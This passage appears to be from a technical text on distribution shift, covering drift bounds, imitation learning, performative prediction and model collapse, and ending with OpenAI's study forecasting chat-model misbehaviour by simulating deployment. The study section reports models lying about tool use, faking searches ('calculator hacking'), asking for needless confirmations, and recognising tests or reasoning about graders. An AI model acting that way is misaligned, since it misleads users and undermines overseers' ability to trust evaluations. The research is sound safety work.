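where the maximum is over all t. In the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, for example, two of the three neighbouring pairs match, but only two of all six pairs do. Four cases are far too few to reject anything, but a similar pattern over hundreds of cases would be strong evidence against IID. To find out how large T could get by chance, the test multiplies each case's estimated contribution by random normal numbers and recalculates the statistic many times.

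The method can detect clusters of related cases and gradual or sudden changes along the sequence. A long enough series of weekly flu figures should fail it, because neighbouring weeks are so similar. Shuffling the weeks would remove most of the evidence of this dependence without making the data any more informative.

A test that rejects IID doesn't measure how much harm the violation does. Suppose a dataset has two million independent cases, and a yes-or-no feature is present in 50% of the first million and 50.5% of the second. The difference is about seven standard errors, so a test that compares the two halves will almost certainly reject IID. But if nothing else changed, no model's error rate can differ between the halves by more than half a percentage point.

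### Can data from human behaviour ever be IID?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the IID assumption unavoidably fails for human data. They write that it is "impossible to sample from a distribution generated by human intelligence adequately", and argue from this that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

A process is ergodic if, in the long run, the average along a single history equals the average over all possible histories. They argue that people and their environments are complex systems, and that complex systems are not ergodic. They conclude that the distribution a model encounters in use will always differ from the training distribution, so low error in training and testing guarantees nothing about later performance.

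Non-ergodicity doesn't imply that the distribution has changed, and one of their own examples helps show why. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all gamblers grows by 5% per round, but a typical gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5% per round, so wealth is not ergodic. Yet if the rounds are independent, the multipliers are IID, and someone who wants to predict the next one can learn from the earlier ones in the ordinary way.

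The coins from the mint are another counterexample. If we pick one coin and toss it forever, its share of heads converges to that coin's bias rather than to the average over all coins. This process is not ergodic either, but the tosses are exchangeable, and past tosses are a good guide to later ones.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. They may be right, but then they need a separate argument that human data change too much to learn from.

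They are on firmer ground if the claim is only that the two distributions are never exactly equal. Language, habits and search engines change all the time, so exact equality over months or years is very unlikely. But a useful model doesn't need it. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old population P and the new population Q give to any event. If the loss is between 0 and 1, then for every model f

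|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ Δ.

If f* is the best model for P and g* the best for Q, then

R_Q(f*) ≤ R_P(f*) + Δ ≤ R_P(g*) + Δ ≤ R_Q(g*) + 2Δ.

A shift of one percentage point therefore changes any model's error rate by at most one point, so the model that was optimal before the shift is at most two points worse than the one that is optimal after it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people use the model for.

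Suppose Δ grows by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, and a developer gets 1,000 independent labelled cases each week. To estimate a fixed model's error rate next week from the last w weeks, the developer must allow for both chance and drift. Hoeffding's inequality and the bound on drift give a total margin of

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 1000 · w)) + 0.001 · (w + 1)/2.

This is 4.4 percentage points for one week of data, 1.9 for twelve weeks and 3.2 for a full year. Using more data helps at first, but eventually the older cases do more harm than good.

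Several methods rely on conditions changing slowly compared with the rate at which data arrive. In *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds*, Ferreira, Lima and colleagues (2026) compare their model's recent errors with those of a forecast that repeats the last value. When the model does worse than this forecast for long enough, they fit a new linear model to the recent cases and keep the old ones in case earlier conditions return. Carnegie Mellon University's notes describe starting a new model at regular intervals, training each one only on data since its start, and giving more weight to the models that have predicted best.

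Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems can work, and cite language models' mostly correct syntax as an example. For a limited task over a short period, then, what matters is how large Δ is likely to be. Developers can measure past drift, as OpenAI has done for chat traffic, but they can only assume a limit on future drift. A new flu strain can make that assumption false within weeks, and a model that learns from CDC figures cannot start to adjust until those figures arrive one or two weeks later.

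## An imitating driver: models that change the data they meet

Google Flu Trends lost accuracy because people's searches changed for reasons outside the model. A model that acts on the world can cause such a change itself. When a program steers a car, each decision affects what the camera records next, so the program partly determines its own inputs.

An early case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that the first version trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. It chose a direction close to the correct one about 90% of the time on new simulated scenes, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

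Generating the simulated scenes took about six hours, and a network trained on their gentle curves had trouble with a sharp real one. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes replacing the simulated scenes with data from a human driver. A person drove at about 4 mph while the network learned to predict the person's steering direction from the current camera image. After about five minutes, the network could drive the same road, including stretches it had not seen, at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed.

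In his earlier paper, Pomerleau had foreseen a problem with copying a person in this way. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data contain almost no images from a van drifting towards the edge or examples of steering back. When the network drives, its own small errors take the van towards the edge. A second problem is that a long straight stretch produces hundreds of nearly identical images, and training on them makes the network lose its ability to handle curves.

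Pomerleau solved the first problem by using software to shift each camera image sideways in steps of 25 cm, seven times to the left and seven to the right. For each shifted image, the software adjusted the steering direction to bring the van back to the centre. To keep the data varied, the network trained on a pool of 200 scenes. Each new set of 15 images replaced the ten scenes that the network already handled best and five others chosen at random. The pool no longer matched the distribution of images from the human's driving, but it was closer to what the network would meet when it drove.

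### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's decisions. The model, called a policy, takes the current situation, or state, and returns an action. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total loss from a policy's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose a task has T steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. Let e be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, which is the average probability per step that it chooses a different action from the expert. The policy's error rate on a held-out test set of human driving is an estimate of e.

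Now imagine the policy and the expert driving identical cars from the same starting point with identical luck. They stay in the same state until they first disagree. If eₜ is the probability of a disagreement on the expert's state at step t, the first disagreement comes at step t with probability at most eₜ. From then on, the policy can lose at most 1 on each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps. Therefore

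extra cost ≤ Σ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ eₜ = T²e.

For T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10 bad steps. If errors did not compound, the policy would make Te = 0.1 mistakes on average.

If all the policy's errors come at the start, it goes wrong on the first step with probability 0.1 and then loses all 100 steps, so its expected loss is 10 steps. If the error rate is instead 0.001 at every step and one mistake takes the car off the road for good, the expected loss is 4.9 steps, almost 50 times the 0.1 expected if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the expected loss from 4.9 to 18.8 steps.

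The bound on drift from the flu example gives the same result, though here the policy itself causes the drift. The policy's states and actions at any step differ from the expert's by a Δ of at most Te, so the extra loss at each of the T steps is at most Te.

The usual test on held-out data can miss this problem. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear model that learned to steer in a racing game by copying a person. Its error on held-out human driving was close to its training error, yet it failed three or four times per lap, however much human driving it trained on. The training and test data both came from human driving, which didn't resemble what the model met when it drove.

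### Letting the learner drive

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken, which goes into the data but does not affect the car.
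3. The learner adds these cases to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Early policies may be so bad that they mostly lead to states a better policy would never reach. The expert can therefore take control on a random share of steps in the first few rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, the racing game in Bagnell's example, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image and set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 cases. A policy trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were so similar and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds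 and never fell after 15. With an earlier interactive method, which mixes several policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

They found a similar failure in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the policy learned to get unstuck.

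The effect is smaller when decisions have less influence on later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained models to read handwritten words letter by letter. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. A model that also used its own guess at the previous letter got 83.6% right when trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger.

DAgger needs an expert who can label states on demand, and it requires letting a bad policy drive. That is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. Pomerleau's shifted images avoid this danger, but he had to anticipate the kind of mistake the network would make. DAgger also can't supply missing inputs. Bagnell describes a drone trained with DAgger that flew between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Many of its crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then flew into it sideways while avoiding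 another.

### What DAgger guarantees

Suppose a policy has error rate e′ on the states it reaches when it drives, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTe′. The proof starts with the expert driving the whole way, then has the policy drive the first step, the first two steps, and so on, before the expert takes over. Each added step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at that step.

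If the expert can recover from any mistake at an extra cost of at most u = 5, then an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.5 to the total cost. If a mistake can send the car off a cliff, u may be as large as the number of steps, T, and the bound again grows with T².

DAgger's training cases are not IID, because each batch depends on a policy trained on the earlier batches. Its guarantee comes from online learning, in which a method updates its decisions as results arrive. A method has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. With a strongly convex loss and enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies does nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy does on all the states collected. This doesn't guarantee a good policy, because even the best single policy may do poorly.

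### When long tasks are no harder

Training only on the expert's data is called behaviour cloning, and the T² bound made it look fundamentally worse than interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is not always so. They train policies with log loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the hypothesis class contains the expert's policy, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Then the extra cost is at most about

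R · ln(M) / n,

up to a constant, where n is the number of demonstrations, M is the number of policies in the class and R is the largest possible total cost of a run. The number of steps does not appear.

A simple version of the argument uses M policies that each give one definite action in every state. Log loss is infinite for a policy that contradicts even one demonstration, so the learner keeps a policy that matches all of them. If a policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a share ρ of runs, it matches n independent demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities, as for the lawyers' candidate models, shows with 95% confidence that the chosen policy has

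ρ ≤ ln(M/0.05) / n.

With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 1.7%, whether a demonstration lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, the extra cost is at most 0.017. If every step can cost 1, R equals T, and the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1.7.

This is consistent with the T² bound, because a longer demonstration has more steps at which a wrong policy can depart from the expert. If a policy departs at one step in 1.7% of 100-step demonstrations, its per-step error rate e is only 0.00017, and T²e is again 1.7.

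Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and found that performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the tasks got longer. The results were similar but less clear-cut in simplified experiments with text generation.

The penalty for long tasks can return when the conditions fail. If the learner fits a separate policy for every step, the bound for tasks scored at every step again grows with T². The same growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts randomly, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The racing game probably did not meet the conditions, since a linear function of the pixels is unlikely to match a person's steering exactly, and the learner used squared loss.

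Error can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) prove that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task for smooth, deterministic policies learned only from expert data, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves.

Suppose a car's distance from the centre of the lane shrinks by 10% per step if nobody steers. The expert's car is always exactly in the centre, so the data don't show how to steer anywhere else. A policy that steers outwards by 20% of the distance matches the expert in the centre, but at any other position the distance grows by 10% per step. An error of one millimetre becomes 13.8 metres after 100 steps. Demonstrations that cover more of the road, as Pomerleau's shifted images do, would rule out this policy.

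### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A steering policy changes its inputs within seconds. Other models change the population more slowly, when people act on the models' predictions. Seldin gives the example of a network link whose congestion can be forecast from past data. If operators use the forecast to reroute traffic, the forecast stops being correct.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction. Let D(θ) be the population that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the population it causes:

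PR(θ) = E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A developer who retrains on recent data finds the best model for the population that the *previous* model caused. A model is at a stable point if this retraining leaves it unchanged, and is therefore the best model for the population it causes.

Suppose a forecast of θ, as a percentage of the link's capacity, leads to an average load of 90 − bθ, where b measures how strongly the operators react. Under squared loss, retraining sets the next forecast to the average load just observed:

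θₖ₊₁ = 90 − b · θₖ.

The stable point is 90/(1 + b). With b = 0.5 it is 60, and a first forecast of 90 is followed by 45, 67.5, 56.3 and 61.9, which approach 60. With b = 1, the forecasts alternate between 90 and 0 forever. With a larger b, the swings grow until they reach the limits of the link.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let s be the most that the population can move when the parameters move by one unit, where the distance between populations is the average distance by which cases must move to turn one into the other. Let γ measure how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change, and β how fast its slope changes as the case changes. Repeated retraining on unlimited data converges to a single stable point if

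s · β / γ < 1,

because each round then brings any two starting models closer together by at least this factor. For squared loss in the network example, β and γ are both 2 and s is b, so the condition is b < 1.

Reaching a stable point does not mean that the model is good. Suppose a newspaper forecasts each week, with probability θ, that petrol stations will run out of fuel. A high forecast causes panic buying, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8θ. Here s is 0.8, and retraining converges to θ = 0.5, where the forecast is correct but the expected squared error is 0.25. The performative risk is

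PR(θ) = 0.1 + 0.6θ − 0.6θ²,

which is highest at exactly θ = 0.5. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would reduce the risk to 0.1. These two forecasts have the same risk, but the first leads to shortages in 10% of weeks and the second in 90%. Even the performative risk therefore leaves out something that the newspaper's readers care about.

The Bayes optimal model is no longer fixed here, because it depends on the population, which depends on the model in use. A test set collected before release can estimate the risk on the old population very precisely and still be a poor guide to the performative risk.

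### People who adapt to a rule

Petrol buyers don't mean to affect the forecast, but people often change their behaviour to get a better result from a model. Suppose the teacher from the introduction announces that only students with a homework average above 60 may sit the exam. Some students will study more, which raises both their grades and their chance of passing. This may be only covariate shift. Others will copy their homework, which raises their grades but not their chance of passing. This is concept shift, because students with a grade of 65 are now less likely to pass than before.

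Retraining may fix this if everyone copies to the same extent. If every student can add exactly 10 points, the teacher can raise the threshold to 70 and admit the same students as before. But if only some students have friends to copy from, grades separate strong students from weak ones less well. The Bayes risk rises, and the teacher would need another input, such as a supervised test.

Spam filtering creates a hostile version of the same loop. Seldin describes spammers as deliberately changing their messages to beat the filter, so no one can assume new spam comes from the same distribution as old spam. A filter's average accuracy on past spam therefore offers little protection. Suppose 99% of spam uses a template that a filter always catches, and 1% uses one it always misses. The filter catches 99% of spam in a random test, but it catches none once spammers notice which messages get through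 and use only the second template.

Online learning can give guarantees without assuming that the messages are IID. A standard method uses a running record, like the one Spelda and Stritecky propose, to choose among K filters at random. Over T messages, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single filter by at most

√(T · ln(K) / 2).

With 100 filters and 10,000 messages, this is about 152 mistakes, or 1.5 percentage points. In the simplest version of the problem, the sequence of messages is fixed in advance, even if an enemy chose it. But real spammers react to the filter, and they would have written different messages if the best filter had been in use all along. Its mistakes on the messages that did arrive therefore don't show how well it would have done in use.

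### Models trained on model-written data

Generative models, which produce text or images, can change their population more directly, because their output can end up in later training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) cites evidence that synthetic content has reached the web, benchmark datasets and labels from paid crowd workers. Training on such data can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality.

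Ordinary sampling error is enough to cause it. The men's heights in the earlier example are normally distributed with a mean of 176 cm and a variance of 49. We draw 100 heights from this curve, fit a new normal curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 heights from the new curve, and so on.

Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean is the point that makes those squared distances smallest. Its expected value is (1 − 1/100) times the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is therefore

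49 · 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 49 · 0.366 ≈ 17.9,

or about 37% of the original. A few lucky runs hold up this average, and in about half of runs less than 13% of the variance remains. The mean also wanders, typically by about 5.6 cm.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 49. But the variance still shrinks in most runs, and its median after 100 rounds is only about 36% of that. Very tall and very short men gradually disappear from those runs, and the model's own output cannot restore them.

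A modest amount of real data prevents this. If 10 of the 100 heights in every round come from real men, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of the original, and the typical error in the mean levels off at about 1.6 cm. Wu and colleagues list similar results for more complex methods, including 2025 work by Kazdan and colleagues on Gaussian models and by Barzilai and Shamir on maximum likelihood.

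Keeping old data also helps. Suppose we know the variance and estimate only the mean, starting with 100 real heights and adding 100 from the current model in each round. The new error in round k then affects the mean of the whole pool with a weight of only 1/k. The expected squared error therefore stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first fit. But the extra heights never improve the estimate, whereas the same number of real ones would have made it far more precise. Whether this counts as collapse depends on which of these we compare it with, and researchers do use different definitions.

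Wu and colleagues divide a model's risk by the risk of the same method trained on equally many real cases. They say a model collapses if this ratio grows without limit over many rounds of training. Earlier work mostly studied one model that trains on its own output, but Wu and colleagues allow any number of models to learn from one another.

Wu and colleagues' result is easiest to see as a diagram with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Real data is a stable source, and so is any model that never updates. If a model gets no data from a stable source, directly or through other models, its errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, that these models collapse, that any model receiving data from them, even indirectly, also collapses, and that no others do.

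A model trained entirely on synthetic data can therefore avoid collapse. For example, a small model can learn from the output of a larger, frozen one, although it may inherit the larger model's mistakes. But a model trained mostly on real data can still collapse if the rest comes from an unstable source. In another example, one frozen model helps to train four others and none of them collapse, but if the first model starts learning from one of the four, all five collapse.

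The theorem describes what happens eventually, which may take a long time. Suppose model A estimates the mean height from 100 of its own samples in every round, while model B uses 90 real heights and 10 samples from A. After 100 rounds, A's expected squared error is 101 times that of a model trained on 100 real heights, while B's is only twice that model's error. B would need about 10,000 rounds to reach the error A has after 100.

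The theory also assumes that the text passed from each model to the next is a random sample of its output. But people who publish text from a language model often choose the best of several answers or edit the text first. This could slow the loss of quality, but it could also speed up the loss of variety if they all prefer the same kind of answer.

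## OpenAI's deployment simulation: testing on the cases a model will meet

What people type to a chat model depends partly on its last reply, so the conversations a new model will have don't exist before its release. The closest substitute is a record of conversations with the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use such records to forecast how often the company's own new models will misbehave.

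The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
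5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The input x is a conversation ending with a user's message. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks the reply for misbehaviour without a correct answer to compare it with. The loss is 1 if the grader finds misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, so the rate of misbehaviour is a population risk.

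Write r(X → Y) for the rate at which the new model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that people had with the old model Y, and r(X) for its rate in its own conversations after release. The forecast is

r(X) ≈ r(X → Y).

Random sampling makes the sampled conversations exchangeable with the rest of Y's conversations. The simulation also assumes they are exchangeable with X's future conversations, and step 5 checks that assumption.

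### Which conversations count

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and anything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or the API, through which other companies' software uses the models.

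The forecasts and the later checks use the same filters, so neither measures the excluded traffic, even if they match perfectly. The lawyers had the same problem with documents that search strings had removed before sampling.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use, and used GPT-5 Thinking for grading.

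The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release and later improved the simulation. They then registered new forecasts, which are the main ones, after release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Getting the direction right

The simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common when the model changes. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

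In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Over all 27, the simulation was right 74% of the time. The Decoder reported that it predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, which is the figure for the large changes only.

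Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Of the other ten large changes, the simulation got nine right and the difficult prompts got seven. The two methods differed only on two changes in violent wrongdoing, which only the simulation got right. There are too few cases to show how large the simulation's advantage is.

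The simulation needs no separate set of prompts for each behaviour, which is a clear practical benefit. Across all 20 behaviours, it got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

### Getting the rate right

Over 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the method, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be 15 or 6.7.

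These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate stays as it was under GPT-5.2. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

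Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, are:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
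| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, also became three times as common, when the simulation had predicted it would almost disappear. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Chance in the simulated sample can't explain the error. The simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and the 95% interval for a count of three reaches only 4.4 per 100,000.

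Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would have a lower log loss than the assumption of unchanged rates. The simulation had lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly higher loss on average, so the result does not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

The choice of loss matters here. When a behaviour has a low rate q and the forecast is p, the excess log loss is about

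q · ln(q/p) − q + p.

For a given multiplicative error, this grows in proportion to q, so common behaviours dominate the average. The forecast for false statements of fact was wrong by a factor of 2.5, yet it added more to the average than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The 3.5-fold error on extremism added almost nothing, although a developer may care much more about extremism.

If we instead measure multiplicative error, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. It seems most useful for behaviours whose rates change, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which ones those will be.

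The simulation also estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The difficult prompts were not a strong baseline, because the researchers converted their scores into rates by fitting a two-parameter line to only three earlier models for each behaviour. The researchers also corrected mistakes in the comparison data after seeing the outcomes, and they accept that the result is not confirmatory. The forecasts they registered before release did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

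### Changed conversations and an imperfect copy

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change, or because the simulation runs the model in conditions that differ from real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. The total error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)] · [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

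The first factor compares old and new conversations with the same model in the same simulated environment, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second factor compares real use with a simulation of the same model on conversations from the same release. If the simulation were perfect, the second factor would differ from 1 only by chance.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The two errors can also offset each other, so a forecast may be accurate even though both are present.

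Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their use of different software from the real ChatGPT to generate replies, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because what a browser returns, for example, depends on the state of the web at the time. A simulation can therefore reproduce every word of a conversation and still leave out part of what the model would have encountered in use.

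OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can prevent users from changing. That seems fair for these two releases. But the factor of 2.5 comes from a single change between similar products, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

### Drift within and between releases

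Real misbehaviour rates changed a lot between releases. Hateful content, for example, went from 11.4 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5 to 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 under its successors. These changes reflect both differences between the models and differences in what people asked them.

Rates also varied from week to week within a single release. For the median behaviour, this variation was larger than the change between neighbouring releases, but for the behaviours that varied most, it was smaller. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) during these periods, so users did not cause all of the weekly variation.

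These results suggest using the most recent conversations available. Williams and colleagues had instead used a long window to include a broader range of conversations. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, 40 days before the period in which they measured GPT-5.4.

The earlier bound on drift is of little use for such rare events. If Δ is one percentage point, a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies could occur up to 1,010 times after the shift.

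### When a model can recognise a test

Another problem with ordinary tests is evaluation awareness. If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in each, which makes the test a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Differences between test inputs and real inputs therefore matter even if the test questions are well chosen.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also checked how often the chain of thought mentioned being in an alignment test, and how often it included "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues report these rates:

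| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Tests for scheming check for deception and sabotage, and tests for reward hacking check whether a model gets a good score without doing the task. Most tests were identifiable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

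Δ is at least as large as the difference between two of these rates, because it covers every event, including "the detector classifies this as a test". Δ between the scheming tests and real use is therefore at least 94.6 percentage points, so a model's behaviour could differ almost completely between them.

Suppose a model classifies conversations as real or test just as the detector did, and misbehaves in 1% of those it classifies as real and in none of the others. It would misbehave in 0.95% of conversations both in real use and in the simulation, but in only about one in a million scheming tests.

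For the simulation, the detector gives a lower limit on Δ of only 0.26 points. Δ could still be large, because another detector might find a difference that this one missed. One difference is already visible in the chain of thought, which mentioned an alignment test about 54 times in 299,000 real conversations and 21 times in 300,000 simulated ones, a gap too large to be chance. A reply under a forum copy of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the lower rate in simulation to tools, because errors and other unexpected events can make a model suspect a test.

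The average for the scheming tests also hides a lot of variation. Nearly all the mentions of an alignment test came from a single test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, and several other tests had none.

Later models may be better at recognising tests. The AI news outlet Transformer quotes Apollo, an outside evaluator, on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Because the model had higher evaluation awareness, Apollo concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

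### Simulating tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Giving an unreleased model real tools would make the simulation realistic but could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex running GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, then the new model, continued the tasks, and GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. To make its responses realistic, they gave it four aids:

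- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

A detector based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

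This is encouraging, but a detector's failure doesn't prove that error rates will match. Recht and colleagues' networks could barely distinguish old CIFAR-10 images from new ones either, yet accuracy was lower on the new ones. A more direct check is to simulate GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and compare the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the rates agree, "just about, within error bars".

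The original conversation helps less when the new model takes very different steps from the old one, because few of the recorded results are then relevant. The simulation could therefore be least realistic where the new model's behaviour has changed most.

### Using public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations, so the researchers tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

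The average error using WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. These are good results given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before any of the tested models existed.

The average hides large differences between behaviours. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar analysis with two more models. The errors for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

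Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, though the increase was not statistically significant. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, which is hard to judge without knowing how certain the model was.

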